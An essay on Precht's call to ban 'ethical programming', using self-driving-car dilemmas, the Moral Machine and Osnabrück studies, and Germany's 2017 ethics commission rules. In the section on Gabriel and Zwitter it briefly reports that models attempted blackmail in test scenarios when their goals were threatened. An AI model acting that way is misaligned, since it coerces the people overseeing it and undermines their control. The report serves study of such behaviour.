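# Richard David Precht on machine ethics and moral decisions in self-driving cars

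## Precht's two claims and the trolley problem in traffic

In his essay *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life", Goldmann, 2020), the German philosopher Richard David Precht calls for a ban on all "ethical programming" of computers and robots. Ethical programming here means building moral rules or weightings into a machine so that it settles moral questions itself. Self-driving cars are the standard test of this demand, because one may one day be unable to avoid hitting somebody, and its software will then determine whom it hits.

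Precht, born in 1964, holds a doctorate in German studies and made his name with popular books. His introduction to philosophy, *Wer bin ich – und wenn ja, wie viele?* (2007), sold more than a million copies and appeared in 32 languages. He hosts a talk show on the public television channel ZDF, and from 2011 to 2023 he was an honorary professor at the University of Lüneburg. The biologist Kuno Kirschfeld noted in *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht* (December 2020) that Precht's essay on AI had been on the *Spiegel* bestseller list for weeks and that Precht influences public opinion. Goldmann issued a sixth printing of the paperback in December 2025.

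Kirschfeld accused Precht of judging a whole field of research by the visionaries of Silicon Valley and of overlooking German work such as that by Cyber Valley, a research consortium with its own ethics board. He also pointed to the last ten pages of the book, where Precht welcomes AI in machine maintenance and medicine. That passage narrows Precht's demand considerably, since it shows that his objection is to software that is supposed to make moral judgements, not to AI in general.

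In his foreword, Precht asks how AI changes people's image of themselves and which limits a society must set if its future is to be humane; he does not aim to explain how the technology works. He argues that for two and a half thousand years Western thinkers defined human beings by their reason and set them against nature. Now that machines calculate better than people do, he wants people to understand themselves as "the other of artificial intelligence", as vulnerable creatures who make sense of their lives by narrating them. The book is mainly about human nature, and Precht discusses traffic as an application of these ideas.

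### Two claims

The demand for a ban rests on two claims, and they need separate tests.

Precht's first claim is that nobody can turn morality into a program. According to the English description of his *Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life*, morality "defies being programmed by algorithms". His second claim is that no machine may decide over human life. According to Goldmann's summary at the front of the German edition, an AI that sits in judgement over people would make society more inhuman. Precht also makes both claims in an interview with the technology magazine *t3n*, rendered in English in a Rotterdam School of Management blog post, *The Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). There he bases the first claim on the machine's lack of emotion and freedom, and the second on the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable.

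A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. An engineer may agree that no program has a conscience but see nothing wrong with a rule that sends a car towards one person instead of five, since other safety devices, such as sprinkler systems, have no conscience either. A lawyer may think that a future machine could reason about right and wrong as well as any judge, but still insist that only a human should be allowed to sentence a defendant.

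The two claims seem slightly awkward together, because if ethical programming is impossible, there seems to be nothing to ban. The most likely reading is that the ban is aimed at the attempt. Engineers can certainly install numbers that rank one victim above another, whether or not those numbers count as morality, and Goldmann's summary refers to "so-called" ethical programming.

*Machine ethics* is the study of whether and how people can build machines that make or follow moral decisions. It covers care robots and weapons as well as vehicles. An *accident algorithm* is the part of a car's software that determines what the car does in an unavoidable collision. A *dilemma situation* is a traffic situation in which every available manoeuvre will kill or seriously injure someone. Accident algorithms are also used outside dilemma situations. For example, a car that cannot stop in time may still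 be able to hit a parked van instead of a cyclist.

A human driver in an emergency reacts within a second or so, often without really choosing. With an automated car, the people who wrote, tested and approved the software settled its behaviour months or years earlier for every car of that model, without knowing anything about the individuals who would later stand in the road.

### What the trolley problem was for

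The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in which someone must choose between letting several people die and causing the death of fewer. It goes back to the British philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 essay "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect". Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die.

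Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer for the one man. She compared this with a case in which rioters demand a culprit for some crime and threaten bloody revenge on part of the community. A judge can prevent the bloodshed by framing an innocent person and having him executed. One person would again die in place of several, yet most people are horrified at the idea that the judge might do it. Foot wanted to know what makes the difference.

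The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moral theology applies to abortion among other things, is one answer. It distinguishes between what a person intends, as an end or as a means, and what he merely foresees. The tram driver foresees the death of the man on the track but doesn't need it and would be glad if the man jumped clear, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. Foot thought the cases were better explained by the distinction between negative duties to refrain from injuring others and positive duties to aid them, with negative duties generally being stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he faces a conflict between negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person in order to aid others, and the duty to aid does not justify that.

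Foot used the tram as an easy case, not to ask how many lives outweigh one. She expected her readers to share her verdict and used it to test principles, which she then applied to abortion.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976 and made it harder with new cases. In one of them, a man on a footbridge can save five people only by pushing a very heavy bystander into the trolley's path, and most people say he may not. In 1985 she added a case in which a passer-by, not the driver, can turn the trolley by throwing a switch. He would kill one person by throwing it, whereas he would merely fail to save five by walking away. By Foot's reasoning he should leave the switch alone, yet most people think he may turn the trolley. The version that newspapers retell is close to this one. In Der Spiegel (2022), for example, a railway switchman can divert the train onto a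 siding where one person is at work. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the passer-by may not throw the switch.

A car with failed brakes resembles Foot's tram more than Thomson's switch, because the vehicle itself kills someone whichever way it goes. But Foot's driver is not at risk, whereas with a car, the people who might die usually include an occupant, who may also have bought the car.

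### From the tram to the car

By the mid-2010s, driverless cars were on test roads, and it seemed that somebody would have to specify how they should handle the trolley problem. According to *Der Spiegel*, if cars are to make decisions in emergencies as humans do, programmers must ask under what circumstances a society can tolerate the killing of a human being.

The psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan asked the public a version of this question. Their paper "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles," published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second survey, which varied the number of pedestrians, 23 percent approved of the sacrifice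 when it would save only one, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to own them, but they preferred a car that protects its occupants for themselves. They also did not want the government to require cars that sacrifice their passengers. Asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale up to 100, they gave a median answer of 59 if the state did not regulate the matter and 21 if it made such sacrifices compulsory. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan concluded that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a law that minimises deaths in dilemma situations could increase deaths overall, because it would keep people in their old cars. Participants could not yet buy such a car, so their stated intentions are weak evidence about the market, but the gap between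 what they approved of and what they wanted for themselves is harder to dismiss.

Bonnefon, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS, later wrote a book about this work, *The Car That Knew Too Much*. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, participants in another survey considered a car that could drive straight into ten pedestrians or swerve and hit one, and agreed that it should save the greatest number. They probably agreed so easily because only the pedestrians were at risk, not the passenger.

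The same researchers, with Edmond Awad as first author, then moved from questionnaires to a website, the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and they clicked on the one they preferred. Each session had 13 scenarios. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. "The Moral Machine Experiment", published in *Nature* in 2018, draws on 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

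Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. All else being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. Their preference for letting the car stay on its course was the weakest of the nine. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries than elsewhere, and stronger in a group dominated by Latin American countries.

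The participants selected themselves, and young, educated men were heavily over-represented. Nobody could answer that the car should treat both sides alike or draw lots. The scenarios also displayed facts, such as a pedestrian's social status, that no car's sensors could establish. The experiment produced a large record of what people prefer when forced to choose, but such a record cannot show that a preference is defensible. Participants preferred to spare the young, for example, but the German ethics commission, which had published 20 rules for automated driving in June 2017, considered it impermissible to rank possible victims by personal features such as age or sex, as the journal APuZ (2018) reported. Awad and his colleagues noticed this conflict themselves. They proposed only that officials should know where the public is likely to disagree with them, not that officials should simply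 obey the majority.

Critics have objected to applying the trolley problem to cars at all. In *Auto-Correct*, Maya Indira Ganesh observes that the problem has come to symbolise the ethics of autonomous driving, and that it encourages people to think that ethical decisions can be automated and based on data. Precht fears nearly the same thing. Foot had used a settled verdict to examine principles, whereas the Moral Machine collected millions of verdicts, which easily leads to the idea that a manufacturer could load them into a car.

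### One brake failure, three rules

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger comes round a bend and its brakes fail. Five people are on the road ahead, one pedestrian is on the pavement to the right, and a concrete wall is to the left. The car can go straight on and kill the five people, swerve right and kill the pedestrian, or hit the wall and kill the passenger. Each outcome is certain, and nobody else would die.

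The accident algorithm could follow one of three simple rules, each with an argument in its favour. "Minimise deaths" counts every life equally. "Never swerve" avoids endangering people who were not in the car's path. "Protect the passenger" is the rule Bonnefon's participants wanted for themselves.

| Manoeuvre | Who dies | Does "minimise deaths" permit it? | Does "never swerve" permit it? | Does "protect the passenger" permit it? |
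|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | The five on the road | No | Yes | Yes |
| Onto the pavement | The one pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Into the wall | The passenger | Yes | No | No |

Only "never swerve" yields a single answer, and under it five people die. "Minimise deaths" saves the five but doesn't decide between the pedestrian and the passenger, because each counts as one death. "Protect the passenger" spares the passenger but doesn't cover anyone else, so by itself it would permit the car to kill the five.

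A programmer therefore needs a second rule to break the ties, and that rule determines who dies. If "minimise deaths" comes first and "protect the passenger" second, or the other way round, the pedestrian on the pavement dies. If "minimise deaths" is instead followed by a rule that spares people who were never in the car's path, the car hits the wall and the passenger dies. If "protect the passenger" comes first and "never swerve" second, the five die.

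Small changes in the facts matter just as much. With a second passenger in the car, "minimise deaths" no longer produces a tie. Hitting the wall would now kill two people and driving onto the pavement would kill one, so the car must drive at the pedestrian, whose survival depends on how many people are in the car. If the car is empty, the same rule sends it into the wall, where nobody dies. The empty car would still hit the five under "never swerve", or if its engineers had written no rule for such cases and had simply told it to brake and stay in its lane.

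## Can morality be written as an algorithm?

Precht does not dispute that engineers could program a car with any of the rules for the brake failure, but he holds that no such rule would amount to morality. His argument has five steps and rests on a view of how human intelligence differs from computing.

1. Emotion and intuition run through human judgement. Precht writes in the book that common sense is not another word for rationality, but just as much a feeling for the situation under the influence of values.
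2. People do not think by rules. Again in the book, he writes that no target function fences in the world in which they decide. A target function is the quantity that a program maximises or minimises, such as its chance of winning a game.
3. Computers do work by rules towards a fixed target, and they do not know what they know. His example in the book is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. He writes that it did not remotely understand what it was doing and could not explain it, and that it had no idea what Go is or why people play.
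4. A moral judgement requires emotions and the belief that one has decided freely. Precht says this in the *t3n* interview, as RSM renders it.
5. Therefore nobody can program a machine to be moral. Precht draws this conclusion in the interview. The most sweeping version of it comes only from the book's marketing: in the English description of Precht, morality "cannot be reduced to a line of code".

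AlphaGo is an awkward example for this argument. Good human players rely heavily on intuition, and AlphaGo won with none of their understanding, so a machine can evidently match or beat a human result by a very different process. To get from intelligence to morality, Precht has to add that in morality, unlike in Go, it matters how a judgement is reached. His claim about emotion and freedom supplies this premise, and most of the argument depends on it.

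### Emotion, rules and cybernetics

Few psychologists would disagree with Precht about the role of emotion. He goes further and argues that without feelings our understanding would have no direction at all, and that even the sense of duty is a feeling. He rejects the view that emotion is an irrational defect, which he attributes to many ancient Greeks and to Kant.

If Precht is right, a machine has no aims of its own, but people can give it aims. A car can brake for cyclists because its designers cared about them. Emotion is also an unreliable guide, since it includes disgust and favouritism, which we expect a judge to set aside.

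Precht's claim that people do not think by rules is true of most everyday thinking. It is less true of morality, which is full of rules about promises, property and killing. Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties is itself a general principle. Precht could reply that applying a principle takes judgement that no further rule supplies. That is a good reply, but it concerns the difficulty of applying rules, not whether whoever applies them feels anything.

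Kirschfeld disputes Precht's picture of the opposing side, on which this contrast depends. In an interview with *Der Spiegel* in August 2020, Precht said that Silicon Valley had adopted the cybernetic image of man as a learning organism that works by reflex, like a laboratory rat. Kirschfeld answers that cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in a 1948 book, is the theory of control loops. When a ship's compass shows a deviation from the set course, motors move the rudder until the deviation is gone. A refrigerator holds its temperature in the same way, and the pupil of the eye regulates the light that falls on the retina. Kirschfeld says that nobody ever concluded from such cases that all human behaviour works like this.

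He is right about cybernetics, but the position Precht opposes does exist, though Precht attributed it to the wrong school. *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (Misselhorn, 2018) recounts that the cognitive psychologist Allen Newell and the social scientist Herbert Simon claimed in 1975 that processing symbols is both necessary and sufficient for intelligent behaviour. That would make the human brain a symbol-processing machine as well.

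Kirschfeld also cites the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, whose list of 735 papers for 2016 to 2018 includes work on how computers can make "fair" decisions. Such researchers want a program's decisions to meet a standard, and they can pursue that goal without believing that the program has a conscience. Kirschfeld's criticism therefore weakens Precht's account of what AI researchers are trying to do, but it does not affect the claim about emotion and freedom.

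### Acting morally without a conscience

A being *has morality* if it grasps moral reasons, cares about them and can answer for what it does. A thing *behaves in line with moral norms* if its actions meet the standards people apply to it. Precht's argument is about having morality, but the safety of a pedestrian in front of a car depends on how the car behaves. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) asks that artificial agents be safe and also adhere to broader normative expectations, which is a demand about their behaviour.

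The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn bases her case for "artificial morality" on this distinction. She begins with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird and must either suck it up or drive around it. The robot is autonomous in a minimal sense because nobody is steering it, and the question is a moral one because it concerns whether one may kill animals for the sake of cleaning. Ordinary models cannot make such a decision, but developers have built a prototype that takes account of insects, with an optional "kill button" for spiders. Care robots, military robots and automated cars raise more serious questions of this kind. Misselhorn argues that they could not do their jobs without some ability to make moral decisions.

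She holds that a machine can have this capacity in a functional sense, meaning that it processes morally relevant information and acts on the result. She agrees with Precht that machines lack consciousness and free will, and adds that they lack self-reflection. She therefore denies that they are full moral agents or can bear responsibility, and she worries that their use might leave nobody responsible. But she does not accept that these gaps make artificial morality impossible.

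Engineers can try to program morality in three ways. A top-down design applies general rules to cases, a bottom-up design derives rough generalisations from single cases, and a hybrid combines the two. In Misselhorn's view, the best approach depends on the field of use. Oliver Bendel, writing in APuZ, calls machine ethics a design discipline that produces both moral and immoral machines, a description that makes sense only if "moral" refers to behaviour.

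Misselhorn uses AlphaGo to answer the obvious objection that the programmer makes the moral decision and the machine merely carries it out. AlphaGo's developers could not determine its moves directly, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules of the game and became stronger than AlphaGo by playing against itself. Precht takes AlphaGo as proof that the machine understands nothing, but Misselhorn thinks it shows that programmers cannot always control the results of their programs.

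Both are right, but Go has an agreed goal. AlphaGo's developers did not choose its moves, but they set winning as its goal, and nobody objects to that. In a traffic dilemma, people disagree about the goal itself. Misselhorn is also cautious here. She finds the case for moral machines strongest in care and sees fundamental moral objections to autonomous weapons and vehicles.

Precht's condition about freedom is harder to assess. In the interview, he asks only that the person making a judgement believe it to be free, which avoids the question of whether human decisions are determined. But a program could print "I decided freely" without persuading anyone. He must mean a belief that somebody actually holds, so the condition requires consciousness, which an accident algorithm does not need in order to brake for a child.

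### A formula for drivers' choices

In 2017 the cognitive scientists Leon Sütfeld, Peter König, Gordon Pipa and a colleague, of the University of Osnabrück, tested whether a simple formula can describe what people do in traffic dilemmas. König's slides, *Ethische Fragen künstlicher intelligenter Systeme am Beispiel von autonomen Fahrzeugen*, present the results. Participants drove a car through a virtual-reality landscape towards two obstacles, which could be people, animals or inanimate objects, and had to hit one. They had less time to choose in the fast condition than in the slow one, and each condition yielded 909 trials.

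The researchers then gave every type of obstacle a single number, its "value of life". The greater the difference between two values, the more likely the driver is to spare the obstacle with the higher one:

probability of sparing A rather than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

In the slow condition, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65.5 percent chance of being spared. Two obstacles of equal value would each have a 50 percent chance.

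To test the formula, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to nine tenths of the choices and used it to predict the remaining tenth. It predicted 91.64 percent of choices correctly in the slow condition and 80.75 percent in the fast one. A more detailed model, with a separate parameter for every pair of obstacles, did slightly worse, at 89.33 and 78.77 percent, because it also fitted chance variation in the data. A simpler model that sorted the obstacles into four groups, with one value each, reached 91.20 percent in the slow condition. König called the result "good news for engineers, mixed news for philosophers".

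Much of the headline figure comes from easy choices, since participants nearly always spared a human over an animal. When the choice is between a boy and a man, even a perfectly accurate formula would predict the individual choice correctly only about two times in three. Still, the study counts against part of Precht's argument. Although people may well decide without consulting any rule, a short formula can reproduce most of their decisions.

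It does not follow that their decisions are right, as a 2018 follow-up study by Faulhaber and colleagues with 189 participants shows. In choices between one person and a group of two, four or six, no more than 12 participants drove at the group. Participants also spared younger people at the expense of older ones. But when choosing between a kneeling adult and a standing one, they hit the standing adult more often. A formula fitted to these choices would give a higher value to people who kneel, which is hard to defend as a moral principle. In the 2017 study, placing an animal beside one of the people also shifted choices between humans. Like the Moral Machine survey, these experiments record people's preferences along with whatever distorts them.

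König also poses a puzzle in which a car must hit either Anna, who stands alone, or Bert and Conni, who stand together. The software could pick one of the three people at random and spare that person's side. Each would have the same chance of being picked, but Anna would survive in only a third of cases, and on average 1.33 people would be hit. Tossing a coin between the two sides would give everyone a 50 percent chance of survival but raise the average to 1.5. Always sparing the larger group would lower the average to one, but Anna would be hit every time.

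Each of these procedures takes a few lines of code, and each treats people equally in some sense. König asks how anyone can design systems for complex situations if people cannot agree on this simple one. This doubt about programmed morality is more troubling than the machine's lack of feelings, because it would remain even if the machine had feelings. König still wants ethics to be part of engineering and calls for "ethics by design".

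### Norms that nobody wrote down

Precht's contrast between people and rule-following computers fits a chess program of the 1990s better than a system that learns from examples. Misselhorn explains the difference with pictures of cats. Programmers show an artificial neural network a great many pictures without specifying what a cat looks like, and training strengthens some connections and weakens others until the network can identify which pictures contain cats. Kirschfeld's example is a robot arm with artificial muscles that had to learn by trial and error to play a table tennis ball in a given direction.

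Strictly speaking, such a network is still an algorithm. It can compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, and its training has a target function. Precht's statement that computers follow rules towards a target therefore remains literally true, but nobody needs to have written the rules that matter. Computers recognise cats very well, although the look of a cat cannot be reduced to a line of code. So even if morality cannot be reduced to a line of code either, that alone does not show that a computer cannot learn it.

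Language models extend this to norms. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including people's arguments about right and wrong, and then adjust them using human ratings or written principles. The models can comment on moral cases that no programmer foresaw. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

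Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported more worrying results in *PNAS* the same year. They gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger preference for inaction when a rule conflicted with a better overall outcome. In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers traced these biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

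High ratings show that people find a model's advice convincing, not that the advice is right, and dilemmas have no agreed answers to check it against. The reversals are more informative, because a person whose verdict depended on whether the question was "should I do it?" or "should I refrain?" would not seem to have a settled view. Both papers tested models that are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the studies do show that a machine can learn to apply many moral norms without anyone having listed them.

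Several of Precht's remarks from 2020 no longer hold. According to the RSM post about the interview, he describes AI as programmed for specific situations, so that it knows from the outset what to do. But a single language model now answers questions about both tax law and a quarrel between sisters. AlphaGo could not explain its moves, but a current model can explain what Go is, why a move was strong and why people enjoy games. Its explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer, however.

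Precht also wrote that computers cannot know their own knowledge. Two years later, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly. That result doesn't refute Precht if he meant self-awareness. But he also thought AI was fairly unlikely to come any closer to human understanding in the foreseeable future, and as a forecast of what machines can do, this proved wrong within a few years.

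His point about emotion is less dated. Precht wrote that a machine does not have feelings just because it detects them with sensors and imitates them in its face and voice. Likewise, a language model does not feel guilt just because it writes movingly about it.

### Gabriel's hope and Zwitter's objection

In the subtitle of his 2026 book *Ethische Intelligenz*, Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, promises to show how AI can advance us morally. In an article for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that January, Gabriel (2026) wrote that he prefers the term "ethical AI" to "ethics of AI". He wants companies to build ethical principles into their systems from the start, for example in new social networks that could compete with today's disinformation platforms. According to the programme of the philosophy festival phil.cologne, such systems could also contribute to moral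 progress and long-term economic growth. In *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*, an interview conducted by Frank for the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, Gabriel repeats that AI can improve moral judgement.

Andrej Zwitter, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of Klagenfurt, thinks nobody can install a conscience. According to Wiener Online's *Andrej Zwitter KI Ethik* (2026), he sees ethics as arising from human existence: from having a body, being vulnerable, feeling emotions, living among others, seeking a good life and developing a character. Systems without a body or a place in a community cannot be ethical in what he calls the strong sense, but developers can train them to be ethical in a weak sense, by producing ethically acceptable results. The magazine compares such a system to a child who says sorry because its mother is standing there.

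Zwitter's argument is a better version of Precht's. He includes the emotions but adds the circumstances in which people acquire them, and he grants the weak sense, which is close to Misselhorn's functional morality. Progress in language models therefore does not refute his version, because he never predicted that their answers would be bad.

*Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (Cruz, 2019) argues that AI will need a body to reach fully general intelligence, and that it would then come to share the foundations of human morality, such as coordination, sociality and a recognition of shared resources. König already counts automated cars as AI with a body. But a car is not vulnerable in Zwitter's sense, because damage does not matter to it. Language models have also become remarkably general without bodies, which weakens Cruz's first claim.

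Gabriel and Zwitter disagree less than their slogans make it seem. In the talk summarised in DLD's *The New Ethics of AI* (2024), Gabriel proposed a system for studying and enhancing human moral thinking, though he allowed that AI may not be intelligent in the way people are. Such a system would not need a conscience, just as a novel does not need one for readers to learn from it.

Gabriel and Zwitter disagree about how to treat such a system. Gabriel's book describes the AI of the future as embedded in daily life, "reflecting, correcting and expanding us". Zwitter warns against saying that an AI "wants", "understands" or "decides" anything, because such words draw attention away from the people who build and control it. When models attempted blackmail in test scenarios because their assigned goals were threatened, he attributed it to goal-directed optimisation, not malice. The experiments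 with language models lend his warning some support, because people trust the advice even though rewording the question can reverse it. To support Gabriel's hope, researchers would have to show that people judge better after consulting a machine, and liking its answers is not evidence that they do.

Zwitter's other objection is that when freedom, security, justice and welfare conflict, as they often do, there is frequently no single objectively correct solution to calculate. This objection does not depend on bodies or feelings. He compares the problem with the law, which nobody can formalise completely and which depends on interpretation, the settling of disputes and democratic negotiation. In the case of Anna, Bert and Conni, a parliament could choose one of König's three procedures and a manufacturer could program it, but no calculation would prove that parliament had chosen correctly.

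## What the German ethics commission decided about dilemmas

Before the German parliament passed any rule on such choices, a commission of experts tried to define what a car's software may do. The federal transport minister appointed it in 2016 to work out "the necessary ethical guidelines" for automated and connected driving. It first met on 30 September 2016 and presented its 20 rules in June 2017, in the transport ministry (BMVI) report *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017).

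Udo Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Its 13 other members included law professors, a former federal prosecutor general, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the heads of the consumer federation and the motoring club ADAC, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. No association of pedestrians or cyclists had a seat. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law in Würzburg, led the working group on unavoidable damage.

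The commission dealt mainly with cars that do all the driving, everywhere or in specified conditions. It conceded that no existing car had the information to reliably predict the consequences of an accident and weigh one outcome against another. It therefore wrote its rules on dilemmas for technology that it expected but could not yet examine.

### Property, animals and people

The commission wanted engineers to prevent dilemma situations. Rule 5 lists means such as better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people in danger, and limiting the cars to traffic environments they can handle. Rules 7, 8 and 9 concern what happens when prevention fails.

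Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority. As far as technically feasible, programmers must make the car accept damage to animals or property if this avoids injuring people. The commission had doubts even about this rule, because property damage can also endanger people. A car that hits a tanker lorry instead of a person causes only property damage at first, but the tanker may leak. Damage to a power line could black out a metropolitan region and endanger many people. The commission adopted the rule anyway because it is technically workable and gives the right result in most cases.

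Rule 8 covers decisions between one human life and another. According to the BMVI report, such decisions depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so they cannot be clearly standardised or programmed in a way that is "ethically beyond doubt". The commission added that technical systems cannot replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver capable of moral judgement, a view close to Precht's.

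The commission's reason was legal. Under German criminal law, a court decides first whether an act was unlawful and then, separately, whether the person was to blame for it. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse him after looking at the circumstances. The court judges one person after the event, and the commission saw no simple way to turn such a judgement into a general instruction issued in advance.

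The commission also worried about who would make the decision. In its example, a car on a mountain road comes upon several children playing and must either hit them or go over the cliff. A human driver may choose to die for the children. If a programmer has made the choice, the occupant dies by someone else's decision, even if it was the right one. If the state prescribes the program, it is also telling people the correct way to die.

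Rule 9 nevertheless sets four principles for unavoidable accidents. It strictly forbids ranking people by personal features such as age, sex and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be defensible". Those who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not.

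### Human dignity and the hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting comes from the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law. In the leading case on dignity and the offsetting of lives, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act on 15 February 2006. The provision had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists were about to use as a weapon.

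The court reasoned that the state would use the innocent passengers merely as instruments to save others, and so would deny that they are persons in their own right. The court did not consider it relevant that more people might die on the ground, or that the passengers probably had only minutes to live. This follows Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The ban protects only the innocent, so the state may still kill the hijackers in defence of others.

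The court counts more acts as using people as instruments than the doctrine of double effect does. A fighter pilot who shoots down the plane does not need the passengers to die and would be glad if they survived. In that respect he resembles Foot's tram driver more than her judge. German constitutional law is therefore stricter than the philosophical debate that produced the trolley problem.

Hilgendorf (2017), in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, explains this strictness historically. After 1945 the framers of the Basic Law deliberately put the individual at the centre of the legal order, in response to a dictatorship that had told people they were nothing and their nation everything. On this principle, killing one innocent person is unlawful even if it saves 100,000 others. However, he does not think the 2006 ruling settled every conflict of life against life, and he considers many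 criminal law questions still open.

In a chapter of the same volume, the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden asks whether the principle still holds when the difference in the number of lives is extreme. He doubts that anyone would listen to a defence minister who, out of respect for the constitution, had let the hijacked plane hit a nuclear power station next to a large city. But he would keep the ban where the numbers are closer, as they would be in nearly every road accident.

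### Fewer victims without offsetting

Rule 9 appears to contradict itself. A program that reduces the number of injured people has to compare numbers, and in a dilemma it will spare the larger group by harming the smaller one, which looks like the offsetting that the rule forbids.

The commission's answer in the BMVI report depends on when the decision is made. In the trolley problem and the hijacked plane case, the people who will die are already identifiable, but when a programmer writes the software, nobody knows who they will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody but harms a few people nobody can identify in advance.

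In the brake-failure example, five pedestrians are on the road and one is on the pavement. If none of the six knows in advance where he will be standing, each has a five in six chance of dying when the car stays on course and a one in six chance when it swerves onto the pavement. All six then have good reason to prefer the car that swerves.

The argument depends on everyone benefiting equally, which does not happen in real traffic. Someone who usually walks alone on the pavement gains little from a program that spares groups on the road, and he faces a new danger. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had made a similar case for minimising the number of victims, also comparing it to vaccination, and Nida-Rümelin had addressed the commission as an expert. Joerden remarks that their own attempt to work out how to reduce risk fairly for all groups leads to a "devil's kitchen"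 of trade-offs.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. However, it thought that requiring the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people was defensible when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many innocent people can be saved. It admitted that it had not finished this discussion satisfactorily or in full agreement, and called for further study.

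### Joerden, Hilgendorf and Merkel

German criminal lawyers were arguing about this problem well before Foot. They call it the switchman case and usually trace it to a 1951 article by Hans Welzel, though Hilgendorf found an earlier version in a 1926 book.

In Joerden's version, a switchman can save 100 people on a train only by diverting it into five track workers. The criminal code justifies harming someone in an emergency only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. Lives cannot be weighed against each other, so 100 do not outweigh five. Killing by an action is also worse in law than failing to save, so the switchman must leave the switch alone. If he throws it, he acts unlawfully, though a court may excuse him. Joerden adds that a passer-by with a rifle could lawfully shoot the switchman if there were no other way to protect the five workers.

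Joerden applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that must either hit another car with five people in it or swerve onto the pavement and kill a child. He concludes that only a program that keeps the car on course is lawful. The programmer could not be excused for writing any other program, because courts excuse people who act under extreme psychological pressure, and he is under no such pressure at his desk months earlier. The programmer also may not leave the choice to a random number generator. Joerden compares that to letting chance decide whether the car drives through town at the legal 50 kilometres per hour or at 100.

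Joerden also rejects the argument that relies on the victims still being unknown. Someone who plants a time bomb does not know who will be walking past when it explodes, but he is still guilty of intentional killing. Joerden thinks the comparison with vaccination fails because nobody programs a vaccine to pick out one person under specified conditions and kill him to save others.

Hilgendorf agrees that killing an innocent person is always unlawful, but he thinks that one wrong can be greater than another. If innocent people must die, he wants as few as possible to die. He argues that saying numbers never matter treats the additional victims as negligible, which fails to respect each individual. He imagines a car that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. In his view, anyone who really believed that lives could not be counted would have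 no objection to this "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm.

His own rule depends on who was in danger to begin with. Suppose three children jump in front of a car in a narrow street. The car will hit all three if it drives straight on, two if it steers right, and one if it steers left. All three were in the same danger, so the car should steer left. But if the car is heading for three injured people on the road and could avoid them only by hitting a man at the roadside, it must stay on course. The man was safe, and steering at him would redistribute the chances of survival. This rule is very close to the exception the commission left unfinished.

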